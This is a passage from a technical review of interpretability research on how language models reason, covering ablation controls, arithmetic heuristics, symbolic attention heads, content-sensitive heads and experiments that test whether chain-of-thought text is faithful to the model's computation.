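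This method removes an ability selectively, but it does not locate what the intact model uses for that ability. Any small change that spoils the answers satisfies the training objective. The change could interfere with how the model reads the question, or add a signal near the end that cancels the right answer, while leaving the original computation intact. Similarly, Hase and colleagues found that edits to facts worked well in places where tracing had not located the fact.

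Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the edit they find may be neither unique nor minimal. Their claim that abilities occupy few dimensions does not follow from their finding that edits of higher rank generally removed less. Any change possible at rank 2 is also possible at rank 8, so a weaker result at rank 8 must come from how the training went. An average over 24 tasks also cannot rule out damage to a closely related ability, because a 20-point drop on one task would lower the average by less than 1 point.

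A useful control would be to train the same kind of edit to suppress answers to an arbitrary set of questions, such as those whose answers begin with a particular letter. If an equally small edit could do this selectively, SCALPEL's success would provide little evidence about how the model organises its abilities.

### A bottleneck or a general ability

For most abilities, low specificity counts against the claim that a component is responsible, but a general reasoning mechanism should affect many tasks. If a model has one mechanism for chaining ordering relations, removing it should hurt performance on problems about queues, weights, dates and schedules. Li and Subramani similarly suggest, about their own results, that models may reuse operations such as retrieving information and binding it to the right item, and that this reuse may help them generalise. The ordering circuit in the invented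 grid could be either a bottleneck or a general mechanism of this kind.

High specificity is also ambiguous. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared six instruction-following tasks. In all six, heads mainly collected and routed information, while neurons stored it and acted on it. But the components only partly overlapped across tasks, and restoring neurons found on one task usually helped that task most. A model could similarly have separate copies of one ordering procedure for people and for parcels. Its grid would look the same as that of a model whose content-bound heads use unrelated tricks.

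Telling a bottleneck from a general mechanism requires control tasks that share everything with the reasoning problem except the inference. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) built such controls for arithmetic in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* Their models calculated "2 \* 1 + 3", did the same calculation written in words, or wrote the expression out in words without calculating it. Across five models, the two calculation tasks had similar circuits even though their inputs looked different. Writing out the expression generally involved a different circuit, even though its input was the same as in the first task. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the circuit for writing out expressions could also calculate reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues suspect that this circuit contained surplus connections because they had fixed its size in advance.

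For the queue problem, a set of tasks might look like this:

| Task | Removing a general ordering mechanism | Removing a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Work out whether Amy is in front of Dan | Worse | Worse |
| Work out which of four parcels is heaviest | Worse | Worse |
| Repeat the second fact about the queue | Little change | Worse |
| Say yes or no to whether the text mentions Amy | Little change | Worse |
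| Recall an obscure fact | Little change | Worse |

The obscure fact should be about as hard for the intact model as the ordering problem, since otherwise a resource artefact could produce the same pattern. Even if the intact model is equally accurate on both, ablation may damage one more easily than the other. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) suggests two further checks for its own ablations. One is to remove different proportions of the selected parameters, and the other is to compare the result with an ablation of other parameters that harms general language modelling equally. If the selected ablation harms ordering more than the comparison ablation does at several levels of equal general harm, a bottleneck becomes a much less likely explanation.

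Only some of these controls allow a double dissociation. The model must read the facts about the queue to order the people, so any damage that prevents it from repeating a fact should also prevent it from ordering. Ordering does not require recalling an obscure fact, however, so the researcher can look for another component whose removal impairs recall but not ordering.

Researchers can also misjudge what counts as a prerequisite. Kisako and colleagues asked their models which part of "6 + 2 \* 5" to calculate first. The circuit for this task did not fully transfer to calculation, and the circuit for calculation did not fully transfer to this task. This suggests that the models may not calculate by identifying the steps in order, as a person would.

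Some components will fit neither column of the table. Suppose a component binds each name to its place in the queue. Removing it would impair the model's ability to order people and repeat facts, but might not affect its ability to recall an obscure fact or notice Amy's name. Researchers could reasonably describe this component as part of general reasoning or as a form of memory that reasoning uses. They should decide which before running the ablation, or they could count almost any pattern of damage as evidence of a reasoning mechanism.

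## Generality: whether the mechanism is abstract or tied to content

A model that can work out the order of people in a queue and rank parcels by weight may use one procedure for both tasks or a separate procedure for each. A mechanism is *abstract* if it responds to the structure of a problem regardless of what the problem is about, and *content-bound* if it depends on the particular words or subject matter.

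### The change-the-content test

To tell the two kinds of mechanism apart, a researcher can change the content of a problem while keeping its structure. For the queue problem, this test has four steps:

1. Find a component on queue problems, and confirm by intervening on it that the answers depend on it.
2. Rewrite the problems so that they are about parcels, without changing the steps needed to solve them.
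3. Repeat the same intervention on the same component, without searching for a new one.
4. Compare the effects.

If the effects are similar, the component plays a similar role in both settings. If the model solves the parcel problems but the component no longer affects its answers, the model must be solving them another way. If the model fails on the parcel problems, the mechanism may be tied to the original content, or the model may have processed the new wording incorrectly before the mechanism could operate.

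Step 3 is easy to get wrong. A new search on the parcel problems will usually find some component that matters, possibly even in a similar layer, but two components with similar roles are not one general mechanism.

A stricter version copies an activation from one kind of problem into another, as in an interchange intervention. For example, a queue prompt states that Amy is in front of Bob and asks who is first, so the answer is Amy, the first-named item. A parcel prompt states that the red parcel is lighter than the blue one and asks which is heavier, so the answer is blue, the second-named item. The researcher copies a component's activation from the queue run into the parcel run. If the answer changes to "red", the component probably carries something like "the first-named item ranks higher", whether the items are people or parcels. If it changes to "Amy", the component carries the name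 itself.

Passing a test after its content is changed is stronger evidence of an abstract mechanism when the change is large, such as replacing a queue with a family tree, than when it is small, such as replacing the name Amy with Ahmed. Content that is new to the researcher may also be familiar to the model, whose training data probably includes text about both queues and parcels. Several of the studies below therefore use random tokens or deliberately misleading words.

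### Arithmetic by heuristics

The best-known evidence for mechanisms tied to content comes from arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Most of the analysis concerns Llama3-8B, which reads any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token and so can give the answer in one step.

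Activation patching first identified a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96. In this circuit, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP blocks in the second half of the model then produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer in those blocks, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to reproduce most of the performance. About 45 per cent of the neurons that mattered for one operation (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division) did not matter for the other three.

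To find out what these neurons do, Nikankin and colleagues treated each one as a rule with a condition and a result. The condition is the set of number pairs that activate the neuron. The result is the set of answers whose logits the neuron raises when it is active. One neuron in layer 24, for example, responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. The classification worked as follows:

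1. Record the neuron's activation for every pair of numbers.
2. For each pair, calculate how much the neuron's output vector favours the right answer.
3. Multiply the two figures, which gives the neuron's contribution to the right answer for that pair.
4. Compare the pairs with the strongest response with those that fit a proposed pattern, such as "the answer is between 150 and 180". If the overlap exceeds 0.6, count the neuron as implementing that heuristic.

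This procedure matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic. Together, these heuristics can produce an exact answer. In an invented example, one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, a second boosts answers from 130 to 160, and a third boosts answers that end in 8, so 158 is the only answer that all three boost.

Two ablation experiments tested whether the model depends on these heuristics. In the first, the researchers zeroed all the neurons for one heuristic and compared problems that fit its pattern with problems that do not. Accuracy on the matching problems fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent, and usually fell less on the others. In the second, they took a single problem, worked out which heuristics should apply to it, and removed neurons from those heuristics. This did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons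 from heuristics that should not apply.

In effect, these experiments change the numbers while keeping the structure, subtraction, the same. Different neurons then contribute to the answer, so the mechanism is tied to content at the level of neurons. It is still more general than a lookup table, because a neuron that detects answers between 150 and 180 responds to thousands of different subtractions, including many that the model may never have seen. Nikankin and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and an algorithm, and call it a "bag of heuristics".

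When the model got a sum wrong, the neurons whose heuristics matched the problem gave the right answer slightly less total support than when it got a sum right. Some failed to respond to problems that fit their pattern, and some raised the right answer's logit only weakly. The model did not lack relevant heuristics, since the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right.

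The mechanism seems to develop gradually. In public checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training, the final heuristics appeared little by little, and removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage examined. The checkpoints showed no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics replaced.

The study covers only sums that a model answers in one token. The method children learn works digit by digit, but a model that reads 226 as one token has no separate digits to work with. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model with single-digit tokens might behave differently. They also defined the types of heuristic by inspecting the neurons, so another set of categories might describe the same neurons as parts of something more systematic.

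Later work on arithmetic is mixed. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, the results for the carried 1 were weak, as one would expect from a model that doesn't carry. But Kisako and colleagues found similar circuits for calculations in digits and in words, which suggests that the mechanism for arithmetic may be fairly general across notation, even if it still depends on particular ranges of numbers.

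### Three stages of symbolic heads

The best evidence for an abstract mechanism comes from a simpler task. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave models two examples of a pattern and asked them to complete a third. The pattern was either ABA or ABB, filled with random tokens. For example, after "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", the correct way to complete "ks ixe" is "ks", because the pattern is ABA. Because the tokens are random, associations between particular tokens don't help. Llama-3.1-70B was right 95 per cent of the time.

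Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves this in three stages, each carried out by a different group of attention heads:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, work on the third token of each complete example. In "iac ilege iac", they attend from the second "iac" to the first. What they bring back is mainly the position of the matching token, not its identity, and this marks the third token as an A. In "ilege iac iac", the match is in second place, so the same token becomes a B.
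2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last token of each complete example, find that both are As, and predict that an A comes next.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, look for the A in the unfinished example and copy the token there, "ks", to the output.

The evidence for the first two stages depends on a clever choice of prompts. The ABA prompt above has an ABB partner: "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest", "ixe ks". The answer to both is "ks", but it is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second. If a component carries only the answer token, copying its activation from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If it carries the variable, the model should now look for a B in the first prompt and answer "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts. Yang and colleagues scored each patch by

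s = D(patched) − D(unpatched)

where D is the logit of "ixe" minus the logit of "ks" on the first prompt.

The test of the retrieval heads used a different pair of prompts. Both follow the ABA rule, but their last two tokens are in opposite order, so the variable stays the same and the answer token changes.

As expected, the patches showed that variables mattered in early layers at the ends of the examples and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, and that answer tokens mattered in later layers. The scores also identified individual heads of each type, which mostly attended to the expected tokens.

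Yang and colleagues then removed heads in order of their scores and tested the model on 40 prompts they had not used to find the heads. For all three types, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They ran two controls, one removing random heads and the other replacing each selected head with the lowest-scoring head in the same layer. In the controls, the probability collapsed only after they removed nearly all of the model's roughly 5,000 heads.

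The paper concludes that the three types of head are both necessary and sufficient. The case for necessity is good, especially because one of the controls is matched by layer. "Sufficient" here means only that changing these heads' outputs changes the answer in the predicted way, not that the heads could do the task with the rest of the model disabled. The ablations measured performance only on the pattern task, so they do not show how specific the heads are to that task.

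The mechanism passes the test of generality for arbitrary tokens. A classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB using the heads' outputs scored above 98 per cent on prompts with entirely different tokens, so some part of the signal must be the same whatever the tokens are. The outputs were not perfectly abstract, because they still contained some information about which tokens were present.

The result also held across three model families. Yang and colleagues tested 13 models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-72B. All the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models did the task almost perfectly when given ten examples, and all had heads of all three types. The GPT-2 models did poorly, and there was no robust evidence that they had symbol abstraction heads.

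As a harder test, Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on letter-string analogies, such as changing "i j k" to "i j l", and on verbal analogies based on synonyms or antonyms. They found the same three stages in both. Individual heads' scores on the letter strings had moderate to high correlations with their scores on the pattern task, so many of the same heads were probably involved. The correlations were lower for verbal analogies, and some were negative.

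The model seems to follow the same strategy for verbal analogies, but partly with different heads (see step 3 of the test). This is weaker evidence of generality than if the same heads served all three tasks. Moving from patterns to verbal analogies also changes more than the content, because recognising an antonym requires knowledge that recognising a repeated token does not.

Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traced the three stages in three model families as the number of examples grew. The circuit was detectable well before accuracy was high, and individual heads contributed up to eight times as much with ten examples as with one. Patching in activations from runs with a different number of examples raised accuracy from 17 to 88 per cent when the prompt had one example, and from 1 to 56 per cent when it had none. A prompt without examples does not determine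 the rule, so the patch must have supplied it. This suggests that the later stages can apply a rule that comes from another run, which is a useful property in a general mechanism.

### When training produces an abstract mechanism

A model can reach perfect accuracy on familiar content without an abstract mechanism. Li and Webb (2026) showed this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small models from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. Training from scratch let them control exactly what the models had seen.

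Their main measure was a *flip rate*. They averaged the activations at the third token of the example, separately over many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts. Then they took an ABA prompt with new tokens, subtracted the ABA average at that position and added the ABB average. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives exactly the answer the opposite rule requires. A high rate means that the model represents the rule the same way across different tokens and uses that representation to answer.

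In one experiment, Li and Webb restricted the roles that tokens could play in training. Any token could be an A or a B when there was no restriction, but under full restriction half the tokens were always As and the other half always Bs, so a model could succeed by learning which tokens belonged to which group. Accuracy on new prompts of the same kind was close to perfect in both conditions, but full restriction reduced the flip rate from 98 per cent to nearly zero.

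They then reversed the roles, so that every token that had always been an A was now a B. Under full restriction, models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but models trained with larger vocabularies passed, presumably because learning the role of thousands of separate tokens is harder than learning the rule.

Variety of other kinds helped too:

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
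| 50 tokens, 2 rules | 0% |
| 100 tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 or more tokens, 2 rules | close to 100% |

Li and Webb measured these rates when each model first reached 95 per cent accuracy. The models with 50 and 100 tokens developed high flip rates after much longer training, even though their accuracy had little room to improve. Two copies of a model can therefore have almost the same accuracy but solve the same problems in different ways, depending on when training stopped.

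A model with a low flip rate may still have an abstract mechanism, because it might represent the rule at another position or in a form that adding an average cannot change. But the failures on reversed roles are independent evidence that at least some of these models had learned about tokens rather than patterns.

The small models developed only one of the three types of head that Yang and colleagues had found, the symbol abstraction heads. Instead of using the other two, they applied the rule through a gradual change in how later layers represented the two candidate tokens. Networks without any attention also reached a flip rate of 100 per cent. The abstract mechanism in a large language model may thus be one of several that can produce the same behaviour, and searching a new model for the same kinds of head could miss the other mechanisms.

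### Representations that change during reasoning

Both these mechanisms produce an answer in a single step. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studied the reasoning model QwQ-32B while it wrote thousands of tokens about a puzzle with misleading words.

In the Blocksworld puzzle, a player rearranges stacks of blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but replaces these terms with unrelated words, such as "attack" for "pick up" and "succumb" for "put down", changing almost nothing but the content. QwQ-32B solved 96 per cent of the ordinary puzzles but only about a third of those with the first set of replacement words.

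Kharlapenko and colleagues made 14 more sets of names for the same 300 puzzles. One used random strings, and the model recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld, so they left that set out of most of the analysis. On the other sets, accuracy ranged from 5 per cent to nearly 50. It was lowest with gardening terms (plant, harvest, nurture and prune), and legal terms were also hard. Words from one coherent domain seem to interfere more than unrelated words.

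The researchers represented each action by averaging the model's activations wherever the action's name appeared in a short stretch of the reasoning. They then subtracted the average over all the actions to isolate what was distinctive about each one. At first, the representation of "attack" in one version had little in common with that of the word for picking up a block in another. As the reasoning went on, the representations of equivalent actions grew more alike, up to about 7,000 tokens, and became more distinct from those of other actions.

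That is only a correlation, so Kharlapenko and colleagues tested whether the changed representations help. They took representations from late in successful solutions and injected them early in the reasoning on 100 other puzzles, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. Wherever an action or a property of the blocks was named, they replaced the activation h with

h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v

and rescaled the result to the original length of h. The vector v came either from the same set of names or from an average over all the sets. If the average helps, the useful part of the representation probably does not depend on the names.

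For the first set of names, accuracy rose from 33 per cent to 43 per cent with vectors from the same set and to 44 per cent with the average. However, these figures come from the best of four layers, and the first set responded more strongly than any other. Across all 14 sets, the statistically significant gains at a fixed layer averaged only 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Their p-values in one-sided tests were between 0.021 and 0.044, and the researchers tried several layers and types of vector, so one or two of these gains could easily be due to chance.

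The control results are mixed as well. Random vectors at layer 20 lowered accuracy slightly, which supports the claim that the content of the injected vectors matters. But random vectors in early layers raised accuracy, perhaps by weakening the words' ordinary meanings. In a smaller set of runs, shuffling the vectors in later layers, so that "pick up" might get the representation of "stack", helped about as much as using the correct ones. That is hard to explain if the gain comes from supplying the meaning of each word.

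In another experiment, Kharlapenko and colleagues overwrote the activations for the disguised words with versions built from the average representations. The model did better when each word received the representation of its own action than when the assignments were shuffled. Subtracting the late representations lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones. All these effects were in the direction the researchers predicted, but they were small.

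The experiment with averages is limited as a test of generality because it averages over all the sets of names, including the one under test. Leaving that set out would show whether a representation built entirely from other names can help with new ones. The existing results support the conclusion that, while reasoning, the model builds representations that are partly independent of the names and that contribute somewhat to its success. But accuracy differs widely between sets, so the names still matter a great deal.

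When the researchers gave QwQ's written reasoning to the base model it was developed from, the base model's representations changed in much the same way, only slightly more slowly. The ability to build these representations therefore does not seem to come from training on reasoning. The reasoning model may differ mainly in that it tends to write enough text for the change to happen.

### Everyday reasoning and content-sensitive heads

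A model may contain both kinds of mechanism, so we also need to know which one drives its answers. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) examined this in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* by giving short everyday scenarios to 142 people and 46 language models. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. In another, a painting replaces Chicago. Turning around doesn't change the correct answer in either case, but both people and models did better with distant places than with nearby objects.

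People were right 71 per cent of the time, and Gemma-4-12B, the model whose answers best matched theirs, was right 61 per cent of the time. Its results correlated with theirs at 0.89 across the kinds of problem. Very small changes to a problem could affect the answers. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79 per cent of people correctly chose "colder" over "warmer" for the coffee. When the problem used stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1 per cent did.

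To look for the source of this pattern inside the models, Studdiford and Lupyan sorted attention heads by what they respond to. For each problem they wrote three variants that changed the relation and so the right answer, such as "south of" for "north of". They wrote three more that changed only the content, such as a mountain for the painting. Then they copied each head's activation from a variant into the run on the original problem and measured

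Δ = LD(original) − LD(patched)

where LD is the logit difference. Averaging Δ over the first kind of variant gives a head's abstraction score, and averaging it over the second kind gives its content score. The heads whose content score most exceeded their abstraction score were the *content-sensitive* heads, and those with the largest difference the other way were the *abstraction-sensitive* heads. For the wider set of models, the researchers estimated these effects from each head's direct contribution to the logits, which takes much less computation.

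They then zeroed growing numbers of heads of each type, at every token position, and measured how well the model's answers correlated with people's. As a control, they zeroed equal numbers of heads chosen at random from outside the two groups and averaged the results over five such choices.

Removing content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the resemblance to people's answers, while removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than removing random heads did. The same contrast appeared in the combined results for 15 models and in a second set of scenarios that differed only in the object mentioned. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models contain both kinds of head, but that the content-sensitive ones make them answer like people.

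Abstraction-sensitive heads may still be important for reasoning. The main measure was similarity to people, including in their mistakes, so removing a head that helped the model avoid those mistakes could make the model look more human. However, removing content-sensitive heads also reduced the model's preference for right answers more than removing abstraction-sensitive heads did, which suggests that content-sensitive heads contribute to correct answers as well as errors.

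The contrast could also be due to the heads' layers. Content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, so some of them may be bottlenecks. Unlike one of Yang and colleagues' controls, the random control did not match heads by layer. Ablating random heads from the same layers would show how much of the contrast comes from the layers alone. Ablation could also understate the importance of the abstraction-sensitive heads if backup components compensate for their loss.

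For the second set of scenarios, the researchers chose heads again using new variants. The new heads were in similar layers to the original ones. This replicates the overall finding but does not show that the original heads perform the same function in the new scenarios.

Two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, were right 90 and 87 per cent of the time respectively, and resembled people less because they avoided many of the common mistakes. They might rely more on abstract mechanisms, or they might have learned better content-bound ones. Studdiford and Lupyan favour the explanation that training has taught these models to form abstractions that suit the task, without making their representations more abstract in general. They could observe only these models' answers, so they could not determine which explanation is correct.

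### A direction for reasoning

Another approach is to look for a single direction in a model's activations that separates reasoning from recall. Jin and Harrasse, in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, present a 2025 study by Hong, Jin and colleagues, *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The direction is the model's average activation on questions that call for reasoning minus its average activation on questions that call for memory. Adding it to the activations should push the model towards reasoning, and removing it should do the opposite.

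The two sets of questions differ in subject and style as well as in the kind of thinking they need. The reasoning set includes school mathematics problems, such as how long Joy will take to read 120 pages, while the memory set includes questions such as what Kanye West does for a living. A direction that separates the sets could therefore represent reasoning, numbers, or the style of a school exercise. Changing the model's performance by moving along this direction would not show which of these it represents, because a mathematics problem requires both numbers and reasoning.

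Based on the change-the-content test, a better comparison would pair two questions about the same text, in which Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. One would ask how many pages she reads in 20 minutes, and the other how long 120 pages would take her. If a direction found from such pairs also improved answers to questions without numbers, such as those about queues or family relations, the case that the direction controls reasoning would be much stronger.

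### Comparing the evidence

The studies differ in how large their models were, how many kinds of task they covered and how strictly they changed the content.

| Proposed mechanism | Models examined internally | Tasks | Result on new content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic heuristics | 6 to 70 billion parameters | Sums with one-token answers | Different neurons matter for different numbers |
| Symbolic heads | 124 million to 72 billion | Patterns, letter strings, verbal analogies | Same heads for random tokens, partly different heads for verbal analogies |
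| Rule representation in small trained models | Up to about 94 million | Mainly patterns | Depends on the variety of the training data |
| Refined action representations | Mainly one model, 32 billion | One planning puzzle under many names | Small gains from averages that include the tested names |
| Content-sensitive heads | Mainly one model, 12 billion, with checks on 14 others | Everyday scenarios | Similar finding after a new search for heads |

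The task explains the disagreement better than model size, which can be the same on both sides. Llama models with 70 billion parameters appear in both of the first two rows, with heuristics for arithmetic and symbolic heads for patterns. In a pattern of random tokens, the prompt contains everything needed for the answer, and the only relation that matters is whether two tokens are the same. Attention heads are well suited to detecting that. Subtraction requires facts about numbers, and predicting what happens to soup on a table requires facts about stoves. A model has to store such facts, and it may store them in a form that applies to only some contents.

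Whether a model reasons abstractly or by matching patterns is therefore too coarse a question. The same model can have an abstract mechanism for one operation and content-bound mechanisms for another, and most interesting problems need several operations. A claim of generality should name the operation and the range of contents on which researchers have tested it. For example, the evidence supports the claim that Llama-3.1-70B has heads that track which of two places a repeated token occupies, for arbitrary tokens, but not the broader claim that the model reasons abstractly.

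Yang and colleagues suggest that the content of a problem might affect models' reasoning because the symbolic heads they identified retain some information about tokens. Alternatively, the abstract mechanism may work correctly but a mechanism tied to content may outweigh it. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could find symbolic heads using random tokens, then examine the same heads on problems with misleading words that the model gets wrong. The error comes from elsewhere in the model if the heads still carry the right variable, but if they carry the wrong one, the abstract mechanism itself depends on content.

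## Written reasoning as a component that can be tested

Because a model reads its own chain of thought as it writes, researchers can treat that text as a component of the system. They can delete a sentence, change a number or substitute different text, all without touching the network, and measure what happens to the answer. These experiments bear on three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Does the text affect the answer?
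- Does the meaning of the text matter, or would other text do as well?
- Does the text describe what the model computes?

### Dots in place of reasoning

The answer can be yes to the first question and no to the other two. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer, with 34 million parameters, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The task is to determine whether any three digit strings in a list add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 10, 73 and 27 do, because their first digits sum to 10, as do their second digits. On long lists, the model failed when it had to answer immediately but reached 100 per cent accuracy when a row of dots separated the puzzle from the answer.

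The model also computes activations at the positions of the dots. Those at one dot can hold the sum of one pair of strings, those at another dot can hold the sum of another pair, and a later layer can check whether a third string completes either sum. Deleting the dots removes these activations, so the text affects the answer even though the dots don't mean or describe anything.

The model learned to use filler dots only from training data that included written solutions with steps that can run in parallel. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, did no better with filler. Dots are also limited in theory. A written intermediate result goes back into the first layer as input, while a dot is the same whatever the model has computed. Dots should therefore not help with problems that need a long series of dependent steps, even though an ordinary chain of thought can.

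Later models can use filler without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer 907 mostly easy competition problems immediately. It got 45 per cent right, and 51 per cent when the numbers from 1 to 300 were inserted between the problem and the answer. Dots and Latin placeholder text worked about as well. With up to 12,000 tokens of real reasoning, the model solved 90.6 per cent, so filler gave only about an eighth of the gain that reasoning did. The rest presumably depends on intermediate results that filler cannot record. On generated arithmetic, filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2 to 31.8 per cent.

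*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) located some of this hidden computation in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Transplanting the cached activations at the filler positions from one example into another swapped the models' answers.

### Reasoning from the wrong problem

Text can also look like reasoning but have nothing to do with the problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod et al., 2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes. A standard search algorithm, A\*, solved each maze and recorded every cell it considered. One model learned to write this record and then the path. A second model trained on the same mazes and correct paths, but each maze came with the record of a different maze.

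Training with swapped records did not reduce accuracy. On mazes from one generator, a model trained on paths alone solved 10.0 per cent, the model trained with correct records solved 79.9 per cent, and the model trained with swapped records solved 83.3 per cent. On mazes from a second generator, the model trained with swapped records solved 89.1 per cent, while the model trained with correct records solved 56.2 per cent.

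Training on correct records did not guarantee valid reasoning either. With the second generator, about a fifth of the correct paths came after an invalid record. Further training that rewarded correct paths raised this model's accuracy from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of valid records fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than its meaning. One supporting result is that swapping some of the records in a smaller training set lowered accuracy, but swapping all of them brought it back up.

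These experiments replaced the text during training, not while a model was solving a maze. They show that a model can learn to do well with irrelevant text, but not whether the model trained on correct records uses its own record when it answers. Testing that would require altering the record halfway through a solution.

### Altering one step at a time

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, made alterations of this kind to chains of thought on mathematics problems. The researchers, mainly from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, treated each sentence as a step and scored it as follows:

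1. Cut the text off after the step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability of the answer that the full chain leads to.
2. Shift the numbers in the step by up to 3, or delete the step if it has no numbers, and record the probability again.
3. Alter the numbers in all the earlier steps, and repeat both measurements.

The drop in probability between steps 1 and 2 measures necessity, N. The corresponding drop with the earlier steps altered measures sufficiency, S, because the step then has to lead to the answer with little support. The *True-Thinking Score* is

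TTS = (|N| + |S|) / 2

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. Necessity (N) is then 0.02, sufficiency (S) is 0.30, and the score, which is their average, is 0.16. A test of necessity alone would have suggested that the step has almost no effect.

Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative. The share was about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

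A step could score low because other steps make it redundant, so the researchers also removed many steps together. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly without the highest-scoring ones. The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on shortened chains. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88 per cent while its reasoning shrank by a third, from 732 to 488 tokens. The paper's figure of 66 per cent is the share that remained.

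A step in which the model checks a correct result should have little effect, because it only confirms what the text already contains. Altering the earlier steps makes it possible for the check to change the answer. In some of these cases, the model still gave a wrong answer right after a correct check. Zhao and colleagues compared high-scoring with low-scoring steps to find a direction in the model's activations, then added that direction at the check's tokens. At the best layer, this made the model reach the right answer in about 51 per cent of the cases, so the model could evidently use the check but had not done so.

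The model must answer immediately, so the score leaves out any effect a sentence has on later reasoning. A sentence such as "let me try small cases first" may decide everything the model writes next.

### Resampling and attribution

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model carry on writing instead. To score a sentence Sᵢ, they proceed as follows:

1. Keep the text before Sᵢ and let the model write the rest 100 times, starting with a new sentence Tᵢ.
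2. Discard the runs in which Tᵢ means much the same as Sᵢ.
3. Keep the text up to and including Sᵢ, and let the model write the rest 100 times.
4. Compare the final answers from the two sets of runs.

The *counterfactual importance* of the sentence is

importance(Sᵢ) = D[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)]

Here A is the answer with the sentence, A′ is the answer without it, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions p and q, which is the sum of p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)) over all answers a. It is 0 if p and q are the same.

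One problem in the study asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 needs only three binary digits and each of the others needs four. The obvious wrong answer is 20, which counts four for every 6. Suppose 80 per cent of runs give 19 when the text includes a sentence about the first digit, only 40 per cent do without it, and all other runs give 20. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

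Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to 20 chains of thought from a model with 14 billion parameters, on ten problems that it solves between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were the most important. When the researchers instead forced an immediate answer, calculations ranked highest. Both results can be right, because an earlier plan may make a calculation almost inevitable, and that calculation then supplies the answer.

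Resampling takes a lot of compute, since every sentence needs hundreds of new continuations. AttriCoT, a method that Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, generates no new text. It removes one unit at a time, usually a sentence of the question or the reasoning, and runs the model over what is left to see how probable each later unit still is. It then fits a linear model for each later unit t:

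log P(unit t) ≈ γₜ + Σ βₛₜ zₛ

where zₛ is 1 if the earlier unit s is present and 0 if it is not. The coefficient βₛₜ is the importance of unit s for unit t. A text of 150 units needs about 150 runs to score every pair.

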